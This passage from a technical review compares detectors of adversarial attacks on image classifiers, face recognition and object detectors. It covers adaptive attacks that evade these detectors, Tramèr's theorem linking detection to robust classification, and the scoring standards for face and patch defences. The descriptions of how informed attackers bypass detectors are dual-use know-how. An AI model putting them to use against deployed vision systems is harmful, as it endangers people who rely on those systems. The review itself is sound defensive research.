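The scores barely depend on the object detector and depend far more on the type of attack. On COCO, attacks that hid objects were almost undetectable, because images contain 7.7 objects on average and a street with six cars instead of seven is still plausible. SCEME avoids this problem by also using the regions that never become boxes, so there is a trade-off between working with any object detector and catching hiding attacks.

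SCENE-BERT also misses plausible substitutions, such as a bus labelled as a car. Yin and colleagues argue that these do less harm, since a self-driving car would avoid hitting either. That is true of buses and cars, but a speed limit sign changed from 30 to 80 would fit its surroundings just as well and could be dangerous.

### Checking a label against movement

PercepGuard, from 2023, checks whether the class that a car's camera assigns to an object fits the movement of the object's box across the image. This check doesn't require other objects in the scene, but an attacker who can manipulate the boxes may be able to fool it.

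*When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) studies a port where a shore camera classifies approaching boats and a separate sensor, radar, tracks their movement. An uncrewed attack boat could pass as a pleasure boat on camera, but it would still have to approach its target. Among boats labelled as recreational that headed straight for the target at 15 to 20 knots, a check on how fast they were closing in on it flagged 94% to 95%, while a check on speed alone flagged 12%. Using both checks together wrongly flagged 4.9% of harmless boats overall and 12.3% of recreational ones.

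These figures come from recorded boat tracks with simulated attacks added, and they assume the camera has already been fooled, which a physical disguise would be enough to do. In a separate test of adversarial patches, none of the 420 configurations made the camera mistake a hostile boat for a harmless one, though patches hid the boat in up to 29% of attempts. A simpler comparison can flag hidden boats, because a radar track with no matching camera detection is suspicious in itself.

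### One object, few relations

A photograph of a single dog offers much less to compare. SCENE-BERT has no other words from which to predict "dog", and Yin and colleagues left single-object images out of their experiments. The box-and-mask score can still be computed, but if each model reports one object, the score can only be 0 or 1, and an ordinary mistake by either model looks the same as an attack. SCEME still works to some extent by comparing overlapping regions of the same object and relying on appearance. A cropped face has the same problem, and a still photograph has no movement to check.

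The missing relations could come from additional models. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector, for example, can compare its scores for many text descriptions even if the picture shows one object. A simpler option is to run a second classifier. *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch* (2018) proposes training two classifiers separately and feeding both sets of class probabilities to a small attack detector. It recommends networks with very different structures, so that an attack affects them differently.

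The apparent conflict with Chen and colleagues' advice to choose similar networks comes from the difference in outputs. Two detectors can both be wrong and still disagree on the number, size and labels of their boxes. If an attack pushes two classifiers to the same wrong label, only the rest of their probabilities could reveal the attack.

### Could several face networks check one another?

Several face recognition networks could in principle be compared in the same way as the box and mask models, but this is an inference. Kilany and Mahfouz list six common detection methods in their survey and describe none of them as comparing face networks.

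The closest test concerns person re-identification, which matches photographs of pedestrians from different cameras by comparing feature vectors, as open-set face recognition does. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Expert Adversarial Attack Detection in Person Re-identification Using Context Inconsistency*, give the same photograph to several networks, each of which retrieves the 15 most similar images from a gallery. For a clean photograph, the retrieved images tend to resemble the photograph and one another, and the networks tend to retrieve the same ones. An attack disrupts all three patterns. The researchers train a small neural network to detect these disruptions.

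The table shows its accuracy on equal numbers of clean and attacked photographs from the Market1501 dataset.

| Networks used for detection | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The attacked network alone | 95.2% |
| The attacked network and one other | 97.8% |
| The attacked network and three others | 98.5% |
| Three others, without the attacked network | 94.2% |

Extra networks helped, but the attacked network's search results alone revealed most attacks. Using only the agreement between the four networks gave 94.9%.

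This might not work as well for faces. Market1501's test set has about 26 images per person, so a search with a clean image can return 15 pictures of the same pedestrian. A face recognition system may store only one photograph of each enrolled person. Its 15 closest matches would then show 15 different people even for a clean photograph, and their similarity to one another would be little help in detecting an attack. A detector could still compare which person each network ranks first.

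1:1 verification has no gallery, and each network returns a single similarity score. If an impersonation attack fools one network, a second might still reject the match, and the system could raise an alarm. But if the attack transfers, both networks accept the match and the system raises no alarm. Dissimilar networks should therefore be a better choice for faces, as they are for classifiers. They would also disagree about some difficult genuine photographs, which would cause false alarms.

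The detection method in *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (2018) shows the risk of comparing networks that are too similar. It compares a face recognition network with a modified copy in which neurons linked to features such as the eyes and nose have more influence. Carlini's *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (2019) reduced the method's detection rate to 0% with untargeted attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

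Using different networks may not be enough either. *LowKey* (2021), a tool that alters photographs to protect people from face recognition, optimises each change against several face networks at once. Attacks on a single network transferred best to networks with a similar backbone and training method, but the combined attack transferred well to every network tested.

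## Do detectors survive attackers who know about them, and does the task matter?

An attacker can treat an attack detector as one more network to fool, much as LowKey targets several face networks at once. Researchers usually simulate this as Metzen and colleagues did, by weighting the goal of fooling the protected model against the goal of evading the attack detector. They then measure how often the attack detector still flags the altered images and, in the better studies, whether those images still fool the protected model.

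### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten attack detectors from seven papers, including the one by Metzen and colleagues. All ten protected image classifiers. The study used three kinds of attacker. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the attack detector, and a perfect-knowledge attacker has full access to it. A limited-knowledge attacker knows only its type and training method, so they train a similar detector and attack that instead.

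Six of the ten detectors did much worse than expected even against a zero-knowledge attacker, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the original papers had. All ten failed against a perfect-knowledge attacker. Five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

One of the ten was the detector by Gong and colleagues, which later did best among the older methods in the FaceGuard comparison. On handwritten digits, it was 98% accurate at detecting attacks that weren't designed to evade it. An attack that was designed to evade it succeeded every time, and the average change to the image (measured by Euclidean length) only grew from 2.05 to 2.31. On CIFAR-10, the change grew by less than 5%. The 97.5% accuracy that Gong's method reached on faces is therefore little evidence of how it would do against an attacker who knew about it.

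Carlini and Wagner also found that the result depends heavily on how the attack combines its two goals. The most obvious combination often made a detector look much stronger than it was, so an adaptive attack may fail only because it was poorly designed. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun et al., 2021) addresses this problem with an attack that keeps progress on one goal from undoing progress on the other. The attack defeated four newer detectors.

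Tests with informed attackers have since become more common. Wang and colleagues based theirs on the 2017 study, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far cite it as a reason for using only informed attacks in the final GraphRectify tests. But there is still no standard test that every new detector has to pass, so readers often have to judge from the paper alone whether a claim is credible.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

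In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) offers a way to judge such claims without running an attack. He treats the classifier and the attack detector as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the image.

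The theorem is that any such system can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2, on at least as large a share of images. The new classifier works in two steps:

1. Run the system on the incoming image x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search for any image x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that the system accepts, and return the label of x′.

Suppose an attacker has changed a clean image x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. The search will find an accepted image within ε/2 of x̂, because x is one. It may find a different image first, but that image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε away from x. The system correctly labels every image it accepts within that distance of x, so the returned label is correct.

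For example, if a pixel's clean value is 120, the budget is 8, and the attacker raises the value to 124, the search covers 120 to 128. Every value in that range is within 8 of 120.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can correct only one flipped bit but can detect up to two, because turning one valid message into the other takes three flips.

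For a neural network, searching all the images near x̂ is far too slow for the resulting classifier to be usable. Its existence is still informative if robust classifiers aren't limited by computing time. Tramèr argues that the evidence points to a shortage of training data instead, and the construction needs no more data than the detector did.

He also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust at ε. However, this detector rejects every clean image on which the classifier wasn't robust.

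### Checking a strong claim

Suppose a paper reports a system that handles 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, meaning that it correctly labels or rejects every altered version within 8/255. The theorem then implies a classifier that is 90% accurate under any attack within 4/255. The best classifier at the time reached about 79% without extra training data. The reported result would therefore imply a breakthrough in classification, which is a good reason to suspect that the attacks used to test the system were too weak.

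Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any that existed. Later attacks completely broke many of these defences. But for defences with mathematical guarantees, the best results for detection and classification match the theorem's prediction. One guaranteed detector for CIFAR-10 came within three percentage points of the slow detector implied by the best guaranteed classifier.

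The Perturbation Forgery detector seems to pass the check. Wang and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.909 on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 against attackers who knew the detector. AUROC doesn't specify a threshold, but if the clean and adversarial scores were normally distributed with equal spread, one threshold would catch about 83% of attacks and flag 17% of clean images. Leaving aside the classifier's own mistakes on clean images, the system would handle between 66% and 83% of images correctly. This implies a classifier with that accuracy at 2/255, which is unsurprising because classifiers could already reach 79% at 4/255. Passing the check shows that the reported score is plausible, but a better attack could still lower it.

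The theorem is consistent with high scores on ordinary tests. It covers every image within ε, including those an informed attacker would choose, and an AUROC of 0.99 against unaware attackers doesn't measure how well the detector handles all of these images.

### Does the proof need a list of labels?

Tramèr proves the theorem for classifiers with a finite set of labels. Extending it to face verification and object detection is an inference, but his proof uses the finite set only to let the new classifier guess a label at random when the search finds nothing. That happens only if the system also rejects the clean image, which already counts as a failure, so the classifier could return any other output instead. The rest of the proof needs a distance between images and a fixed rule for whether an output is correct.

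Face verification meets both conditions. The system takes two photographs, one of which the attacker changes, and outputs "match" or "no match", so there are two labels even if the system has never seen the people before. A 1:N search also meets them, with one label for each enrolled person and one for "nobody". Detecting altered faces should therefore be nearly as hard as matching them robustly. To check a published claim this way, a reader would also need to know how robust the best face matchers are.

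For object detection, the rule could be that every real object has a correctly labelled box with an IoU of at least 0.5 and that there are no extra boxes. The proof still works, because any accepted image within ε of the clean one must have an acceptable set of boxes, which the slow version can return. However, object detectors often break this rule on clean street scenes, and the theorem implies very little about a system that gets only a few clean scenes fully right. A narrower rule, such as "the stop sign is found", would be more useful.

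The reverse direction fails for boxes. It relies on rejecting an image when a nearby image gets a different answer, but two acceptable boxes can be very different. For example, a box over the left half of the true box and a box over its right half each have an IoU of 0.5 with the true box, but they don't overlap each other. So an object detector could be robust by the rule above and still give answers that vary enough to make the slow detector reject clean images.

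Patches may be a more important exception. Suppose the distance between two images is the number of patches of a given size needed to cover all the pixels that differ. This distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so the theorem applies, and a detector robust to any two patches would imply a classifier robust to any one. But a detector robust to a single patch implies only a classifier robust to half a patch, which amounts to none because the distance counts whole patches. Detecting a single patch could therefore be much easier than recovering the correct answer, so a strong claim about detecting one is less suspicious than a similar claim about faint noise.

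### Informed attacks on detectors for classifiers

Perturbation Forgery kept most of its performance on CIFAR-10 when attackers knew about the detector. Wang and colleagues ran five such attacks, and the AUROC ranged from 0.902 to 0.918, compared with over 0.99 in ordinary tests. The attacks gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and evading the detector. Wang and colleagues did not report results for other weights or how many of the altered images still fooled the classifier.

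The same paper reports AUROCs of 0.993 to 0.994 on ImageNet100 for three strong attacks that it calls "adaptive attacks". The attacker had no knowledge of the detector, so these scores belong with the ordinary tests. The attacks are adaptive only in the sense that such methods adjust to defences in general.

The detector that compares an image with 70 text descriptions lost more performance. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested it with three informed attacks, and its average AUROC was 0.793 on CIFAR-10 and 0.838 on STL-10. In ordinary tests with the same attacks on a very similar model, it had scored 0.980 to 0.999. The attack that shifts pixels caused the largest drop, from 0.999 to 0.769 on CIFAR-10. The detector still did better than four older methods, which averaged 0.648 to 0.752 against attacks aimed at them. The paper barely describes the informed attacks, so it is difficult to judge how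 strong they were.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far base all of GraphRectify's final scores on informed attacks with a budget of 8/255. These attacks cut the classifier's accuracy from 85% on clean images to 9%, so attacks that failed to fool the classifier can't explain the detector's average AUROC of 0.877.

A closer look at the four attacks suggests that a better one might do more damage to the detector:

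| Informed attack on GraphRectify | Steps | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 0.836 |
| PGD | 20 | 0.874 |
| C&W-style | 40 | 0.885 |
| APGD-style (PGD with adjusted step sizes) | 100 | 0.912 |

The longest attack was the easiest to detect, although more steps should make an attack better at both fooling the classifier and evading the detector. The extra steps may have further increased the classifier's error rather than improving evasion. Alternatively, the detector may recognise iterative noise more easily because it was trained on PGD. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used only one weight to balance the two goals, so their results can't separate these explanations, and they call for stronger adaptive attacks.

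LiBRe did far worse than any of these, with AUROCs of 0.04 to 0.25 on seven of ten informed attacks. Part of the difference may come from the test, which allowed perturbations of up to 16/255, two to four times the limit in the other tests.

### Informed attacks on face detectors

Massoli and colleagues tested a face attack detector against attackers who knew about it. The share of altered images that escaped detection rose from about 20% to about 99% when the attack went from weighting evasion equally with fooling the face matcher to weighting it ten times as much. There may be other such tests, but no reliable count is available. LiBRe and Perturbation Forgery, the two detectors with the broadest face results, were tested against informed attackers only on ordinary images, not faces, at least in the main Perturbation Forgery paper.

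The jump from 20% to 99% also suggests that the classification results above may overstate robustness. If Massoli and colleagues had tried only equal weights, as the Perturbation Forgery and GraphRectify tests did, their detector would have looked fairly robust.

### Informed attacks on object detection

In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit tested their comparison of boxes and masks against two kinds of informed attack. A joint attack raises the error of both models. An adaptive attack also pushes their outputs to agree. The table shows both models' mAP and the consistency score C, where a lower C makes the attack easier to detect.

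| Attack | Object detector's mAP | Segmentation model's mAP | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| On the object detector only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| On the segmentation model only | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Joint | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Adaptive | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The attacker increased agreement while giving up little damage, since both models were still practically useless under the adaptive attack. The gap to the clean score of 0.91 was large enough to keep the AUC at 0.95, even when the attacker put a weight of 0.995 on agreement and 0.005 on damage. These weights are less extreme than they look, because they also compensate for the different scales of the two terms.

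A better attack would probably lower the AUC, for two reasons. First, the attack made the models' candidate objects similar before duplicates were removed, but the detector counts matches among the final boxes and masks. The attack was therefore optimising something slightly different from what the detector measures, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that its loss could be improved. Second, the attack destroyed almost the entire output, whereas an attacker who only wanted to hide one pedestrian from both models would leave every other box and mask in place. If nine boxes and nine masks remained and all of them matched, C would be exactly 1, and no threshold could catch the attack. The paper doesn't test this case.

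Byrd Victorica and colleagues gave a patch attacker access to SpaNN and tested five patches at each of seven weights on evading SpaNN, from 0 to 0.95. They ran this test only on object detection, using photographs of people from INRIA. As the weight rose, SpaNN caught fewer patches, but the patches' success at hiding people fell faster. They conclude that SpaNN is robust to an informed attacker.

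That conclusion doesn't quite follow. An operator needs to know how often a patch both works and escapes detection, but the study measures the two separately. Suppose, using invented figures, that an ordinary patch works on 60% of images and SpaNN catches 95% of them. If the two are independent, 3% of attacks succeed unnoticed (0.60 × 0.05). If a stealthier patch works on only 30% of images and SpaNN catches 80%, the share doubles to 6% (0.30 × 0.20), even though effectiveness has halved and detection has fallen by less than a sixth. The real figures could show either an increase or a decrease.

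The patches designed to evade SpaNN also evaded other detectors. Detection by Themis and Jedi fell well below what their own papers reported for informed attackers. NAPGuard's detection dropped sharply at the highest weight, by more than SpaNN's did. Some of the drop for Themis and Jedi is expected, because both do worse on ineffective patches.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) covers more defences, most of which remove the patch so that the object detector can find people again. Informed attackers easily bypassed SAC, which uses a segmentation network to find patches. They had little effect on PAD, which looks for regions that don't match their surroundings. DIFFender and NutNet are both based on generative models, and DIFFender held up better.

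### Robust, or just hard to optimise against?

Most informed attacks follow gradients, so they need to know how a small change to each pixel would affect the detector's output. Some detectors make this hard to calculate. If a detector counts how many points exceed a threshold, a tiny change to one pixel usually leaves the count the same, and the gradient is zero. If a detector uses random noise, the gradient differs on every run. The attack then fails, even though many images may evade the detector. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described this problem in 2018, writing that such gradients give a "false sense of security". An attacker can get around it by replacing the difficult step with a smooth approximation, averaging the gradient over many runs, or using a method that needs no gradients.

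This objection applies to PAD and DIFFender. The 2025 patch study attributes PAD's robustness partly to its use of SAM, a large segmentation model that makes gradients difficult to optimise, and DIFFender's to the randomness of its diffusion model. Both explanations concern how hard it is to find a successful attack. PAD also takes about 32 seconds per image, so an attack with 1,000 steps would take almost nine hours per image. That would discourage a casual attacker, but not one with many rented processors, and the operator must also spend 32 seconds on every image.

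The study's explanation for Jedi and Z-Mask is more reassuring. Jedi looks for high entropy, and Z-Mask looks for unusually strong activations. A patch could avoid Jedi by lowering its entropy or Z-Mask by causing weaker activations, but the study says either change also makes the patch less effective. If this is true, an attacker can't escape the trade-off with a better optimiser. The argument rests on experience, though. Nobody has proved that every effective patch needs high entropy, and some natural-looking patches are already effective without it.

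The same objection applies to SpaNN, because it counts and clusters points at 20 thresholds. Byrd Victorica and colleagues don't explain in the main text how their attack computes gradients through these steps. GraphRectify uses only smooth operations, and the attacker in LiBRe's test could calculate gradients through all 20 copies, so their lower scores are probably more reliable than some of the higher ones.

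A useful way to check an attack is to remove the perturbation budget. An attacker who can change every pixel freely could replace the picture with a clean photograph of something else, which no detector should flag. If the attack still fails, it is flawed, and its results with a small budget are weak evidence that the detector is robust.

### Does the task make a difference?

None of these studies ran the same informed attack on the same detector for two tasks, so the scores can't show which task is safest:

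| Task | Attack detector | Budget | Ordinary attack | Informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Perturbation Forgery, CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | AUROC over 0.99 | AUROC 0.909 |
| Classification | GraphRectify, three datasets | 8/255 | Not reported | AUROC 0.877 |
| Classification | LiBRe, ImageNet | 16/255 | AUROC 0.98 to 1.00 | AUROC 0.04 to 0.25 on seven of ten attacks |
| Face matching | Massoli and colleagues | Not comparable | AUROC about 0.97 on targeted attacks | 20% to 99% of images escaped |
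| Object detection | Boxes and masks, BDD100k | 16/255 | AUC 0.85 to 0.999, depending on the models | AUC 0.95 |

Detectors appear to hold up best in object detection, but this may be because the attacker there had to disrupt a whole street scene and used an imperfect measure of agreement. Scores within classification alone range from 0.04 to 0.91, which suggests that the detector and the design of the attack matter more than the task.

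The task probably affects what an attacker has to give up to evade an attack detector. In object detection, the attacker can settle for hiding one object and leave the rest of the scene alone. In face verification, an impersonator has to bring the features close to the target's, which leaves less freedom to evade the attack detector. A printed patch has to keep working as the viewing distance and angle change, so it may lose more effectiveness for each gain in stealth than a digital change made for a single image.

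## Which published scores can be compared across tasks?

An attack detector's scores can differ more between two papers than between two tasks. LiBRe flags an image when 20 copies of a network's last block produce inconsistent outputs for it. Deng and colleagues, who developed it, reported an AUROC against MIM (another name for MI-FGSM) of 0.996 on ImageNet and 0.999 to 1.000 on faces. When Wang and colleagues tested LiBRe as a baseline for Perturbation Forgery, it scored 0.873 against MIM on ImageNet100. In the same tests, it scored 0.535 on faces against TIPIM (a gradient attack), 0.814 against adversarial glasses, 0.974 against stickers and 0.999 against masks.

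At an AUROC of 0.996, a detector puts 4 of every 1,000 pairs of clean and attacked images in the wrong order. At 0.873 it gets nearly 130 wrong, roughly 30 times as many. The two tests differed in at least these ways:

| | Deng and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation budget | 16/255 | 4/255, with no such limit on glasses, stickers and masks |
| Iterative attacks | 20 steps of 1/255 | 10 steps of 2/255 |
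| Ordinary images | ImageNet | ImageNet100 |
| Face images | Six collections, including LFW | LFW |
| Face attacks | Nine gradient attacks | TIPIM, glasses, stickers and masks |
| Who ran LiBRe | Its developers | Developers of a competing detector |

The smaller budget probably explains part of the drop. Deng and colleagues matched LiBRe's training noise to their own attack budget, with a maximum of 8/255 to 32/255 on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues don't say in their main paper whether they kept those settings or scaled the noise down. If they kept them, LiBRe was trained on noise at least twice as large as the attacks it had to detect. Otherwise, they tested a detector trained differently from the one Deng and colleagues evaluated.

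It is also unclear which network the attacks targeted. Wang and colleagues assume the attacker has the protected model but doesn't know the detector. With LiBRe, the protected model and the detector are the same network, so the attacker could have used either the original network or the fine-tuned one with 20 copies.

LiBRe scored 0.873 against MIM on ImageNet100 and 0.535 against TIPIM on faces, both with a budget of 4/255, so the budget can't explain the gap of 0.34. The gap must come from the images, the network or the attack, but the test doesn't separate their effects. LiBRe also scored 0.999 against masks on faces, so the TIPIM score doesn't show that it is bad at faces in general.

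Running the developers' code on their own ImageNet test, changing only the perturbation budget to 4/255, would isolate the effect of the budget. Neither paper includes this experiment.

### LID under the same two tests

Both papers also tested LID. Deng and colleagues trained it separately for each attack, whereas Wang and colleagues tested it only on attacks it had not seen in training. The table compares results on the four attacks both papers used.

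| Attack | LiBRe, Deng and colleagues | LID, Deng and colleagues | LiBRe, Wang and colleagues | LID, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.984 | 0.999 | 0.926 | 0.978 |
| PGD | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.955 | 0.975 |
| MIM | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.873 | 0.915 |
| DIM | 1.000 | 0.762 | 0.924 | 0.894 |

LID scored 0.762 against DIM in one paper and 0.894 in the other, although the second test should have been harder because the attack was unseen and its budget was a quarter of the size. Some other difference, such as the code, the data or the protected network, must have raised the score by at least 0.13. Differences that neither paper discusses can therefore affect scores as much as the ones they report.

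The rankings were more stable than the scores. LID beat LiBRe on BIM, PGD and MIM in both papers, and LiBRe beat LID on DIM in both. A ranking from one paper may therefore apply elsewhere even when the scores differ.

The ranking of detectors also depends on the choice of attacks. Deng and colleagues emphasise the worst case, where LiBRe scored 0.983 on ImageNet, far ahead of LID's 0.762. Over the eight attacks that Wang and colleagues ran on ImageNet100, LID was ahead, with a worst score of 0.894 against LiBRe's 0.857.

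### AUROC and accuracy

One clear advantage of AUROC over accuracy for comparisons is that it doesn't depend on what fraction of the test images are adversarial. For example, a detector that catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of clean images is 97% accurate on a balanced test, but the same detector is 98.6% accurate if there are nine clean images for every attacked one.

Neither measure removes differences in the attacks or the data. In 2021, Aldahdooh and colleagues removed these differences for image classification by testing eight attack detectors in one framework, on the same four datasets and against the same attacks. They also released the framework so that other researchers could add detectors. Their comparison can't show how a detector's performance changes when the model outputs a similarity score or a set of boxes instead of a class.

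### Error rates for faces

A face recognition system with an attack detector decides whether the image is an attack and whether the faces match. False acceptance and false rejection rates describe the matching decision. A paper can report a very low false acceptance rate without measuring attack detection, because researchers normally measure that rate on ordinary photographs of different people.

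The equal error rate can describe either decision. Researchers can find the threshold where an attack detector's two error rates match only if they have the scores of the test attacks, which an operator doesn't have in advance. The equal error rate is therefore useful for ranking detectors on one test, but it doesn't predict how often a deployed detector will be wrong.

For presentation attacks, such as printed photographs and masks, there is an international standard called ISO/IEC 30107-3. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), defines these rates among others:

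| Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| APCER | Share of attacks of one kind that the attack detector classifies as genuine |
| BPCER | Share of genuine attempts that the attack detector classifies as attacks |
| IAPAR | Share of impersonation attacks of one kind that the whole system accepts |
| RIAPAR | IAPAR plus the share of genuine users the system rejects, at a fixed threshold |

BPCER is the same as a false positive rate, and APCER is 100% minus the detection rate for one kind of attack. IAPAR counts only the attacks that the detector misses and the matcher accepts. Suppose an attack detector misses 20% of silicone masks and the matcher accepts half of those as the target. APCER is 20%, but IAPAR is 10%. A study of adversarial images that counts only effective attacks measures something closer to IAPAR.

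The standard requires separate results for each kind of attack because an average can hide complete failure on one kind. In ISO/IEC's example, two systems are tested on ten kinds of attack. The first detects every attack of nine kinds and none of the tenth, for an average of 90%, while the second detects 85% of each kind. An attacker who discovers the tenth kind can defeat the first system every time, despite its higher average. An AUROC averaged over many adversarial attacks has the same problem.

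ISO/IEC also warns that these error rates are "not necessarily comparable across similar tests", partly because they depend on the skill of the tester who makes the masks. Error rates for adversarial images similarly depend on the quality of the attack code.

### Using these rates for adversarial faces

ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only attacks at the camera, not digitally altered photographs, but researchers also use its error rates for those images. *Unified Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection* (2024) and *Joint Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection Via Simulating Spoofing Clues* (2024) both report ACER, the average of APCER and BPCER, for detectors of physical and digital attacks.

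This is reasonable, but readers have to check which attacks the rates cover. The digital attacks in the second paper come from six adversarial algorithms and six that edit the face in other ways, so a single error rate over all twelve doesn't measure how well a detector finds adversarial images.

The second paper defines BPCER as FN/(FN + TP), where FN is the number of false negatives and TP the number of true positives. This is correct only if a genuine face counts as "positive". Most research on attack detectors counts an attack as positive, and the same formula would then give the share of missed attacks. Anyone who combines raw counts from papers that define "positive" differently could easily swap missed attacks and false alarms.

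Even on a single test, the choice of measure can decide which detector comes out ahead. The first paper reports four measures for each detector, on a test with both physical and digital attacks:

| Detector | ACER (lower is better) | Accuracy | AUC | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.35% | 98.83% | 99.79% | 1.18% |
| Auxiliary | 1.13% | 98.68% | 99.82% | 1.23% |
| The paper's baseline | 0.79% | 99.44% | 99.96% | 0.53% |
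| The paper's full method | 0.52% | 99.45% | 99.96% | 0.53% |

ResNet50 has better accuracy and equal error rate than Auxiliary, a detector designed for physical attacks, but worse ACER and AUC. The full method has the same AUC and equal error rate as the baseline, but its ACER is a third lower, probably because its threshold is better placed rather than because it separates real and attacked faces better.

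ACER also gives equal weight to missed attacks and false alarms. In a test of 18 commercial systems for the US Department of Homeland Security, one system passed after wrongly flagging 4.8% of genuine users and missing 3.3% of attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Another missed no attacks but failed because it flagged about 6% of genuine users, over the 5% limit. The failed system would have had the better ACER, at about 3.0% compared with 4.05%.

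Fixing one error rate and reporting the other is more informative. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 algorithms for NIST this way on about 20,000 physical attacks and 21,000 genuine attempts. They report the share of attacks missed when false alarms are fixed at 1%, which suits airport gates, where few travellers are attackers and delays are disruptive. They also report the false alarm rate when misses are fixed at 1%, which suits access to bank accounts.

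A task can look much harder on one measure than on the other. Ngan and colleagues used 619 images of one undisclosed kind of attack to test algorithms that detect impersonation and algorithms that detect evasion. With false alarms fixed at 1%, the best impersonation algorithm missed 13% of the attacks and the best evasion algorithm missed 62%. With misses fixed at 1%, evasion no longer looked harder, as the best impersonation algorithm wrongly flagged 20.0% of genuine images and the best evasion algorithm 19.1%. The smaller number of evasion entries, 27 of the 82 algorithms, may explain part of the gap in misses.

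Their test also excludes injection attacks, in which an attacker feeds images into the system digitally. An ISO/IEC standard for testing against these attacks is in development and builds on a European specification, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports that publication is planned for 2027. The standard may not settle how to score adversarial noise, because injection concerns how an image enters the system rather than how someone altered its pixels.

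### Three ways to score a patch defence

The most common measure in object detection is average precision (AP). Suppose a photograph shows three people and the detector reports three boxes. Ranked from most to least confident, the boxes are right, wrong and right. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, so it is 1/1 when the detector finds the first person and 2/3 when it finds the second. The detector misses the third person, which counts as 0. In its simplest form, AP is the average of these three values, (1 + 0.67 + 0)/3 = 0.56, or 56 on a scale of 0 to 100.

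AP can't be read as a measure of attack detection without knowing what the boxes are supposed to contain. NAPGuard scored an AP of 98.7 for finding patches in its developers' test. In a 2025 benchmark, the AP for finding people was 75.94 with NAPGuard as the defence. The second score measures whether the people can be detected again after NAPGuard has removed the patches, so it isn't a failed replication of the first.

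The attack success rate measures how often an attack still works with the defence in place. A lower rate is better for the defender, unlike with AP.

Mask overlap measures how precisely a defence locates the patch. The benchmark, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, uses two versions:

SmIoU = ΣTP / Σ(TP + FP + FN)

NmIoU = average over images of TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of patch pixels the defence marks, FP is the number of background pixels it marks, and FN is the number of patch pixels it misses. SmIoU adds up these counts over all images before dividing, so large patches have more influence on the score. Suppose a defence marks a patch of 10,000 pixels perfectly in one image and completely misses a patch of 100 pixels in another. SmIoU is 10,000/10,100 = 0.99, but NmIoU is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

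### A benchmark of 11 patch defences

Zheng, Sun and colleagues built the benchmark because earlier papers had used different patches, positions and settings. They made 94 patches with 13 attack methods against 11 object detectors. They placed each patch on people in photographs from INRIA and COCO, which gave 94,000 images of 416 by 416 pixels. The attacker had full access to the object detector but did not account for the defence in the main test.

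The table shows results for nine of the defences against patches that hide people. The mean is over the 11 object detectors, and the last column gives the result for the least favourable combination of patch and object detector.

| Defence | Mean AP for people | Lowest AP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.74 | Not reported |
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 |
| PAD | 76.12 | 40.99 |
| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 |
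| LGS | 71.58 | 29.55 |
| AdYOLO | 63.12 | 26.59 |
| SAC | 60.88 | 20.62 |
| Jedi | 58.85 | 18.96 |
| Z-Mask | 56.71 | 6.43 |
| DIFFender | 56.23 | 11.98 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that NAPGuard located the patches best, by a wide margin, but that NutNet protected the object detectors best, although it was only average at locating patches. NutNet also had the lowest attack success rate and took only about 71 milliseconds per image.

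However, NutNet's mean AP is only 0.59 points higher than NAPGuard's. NAPGuard had the highest mean on five of the 11 object detectors, NutNet on four and PAD on two. On YOLOv7, the AP was 63.66 with NutNet, below the 65.14 without any defence. NutNet's better worst case is a stronger argument for it than its mean.

Results for five patch attacks show how loosely the two goals are connected. Overlap here is SmIoU on a scale of 0 to 100.

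| Attack | AP, no defence | NAPGuard's overlap | AP with NAPGuard | NutNet's overlap | AP with NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 36.57 | 77.18 | 79.21 | 18.05 | 68.03 |
| AdvPatch | 33.89 | 65.18 | 74.36 | 20.80 | 72.32 |
| TC-EGA | 44.41 | 49.23 | 68.20 | 43.79 | 80.16 |
| GNAP | 73.48 | 10.59 | 81.26 | 38.86 | 80.50 |
| DM-NAP | 71.23 | 35.01 | 74.01 | 13.04 | 81.32 |

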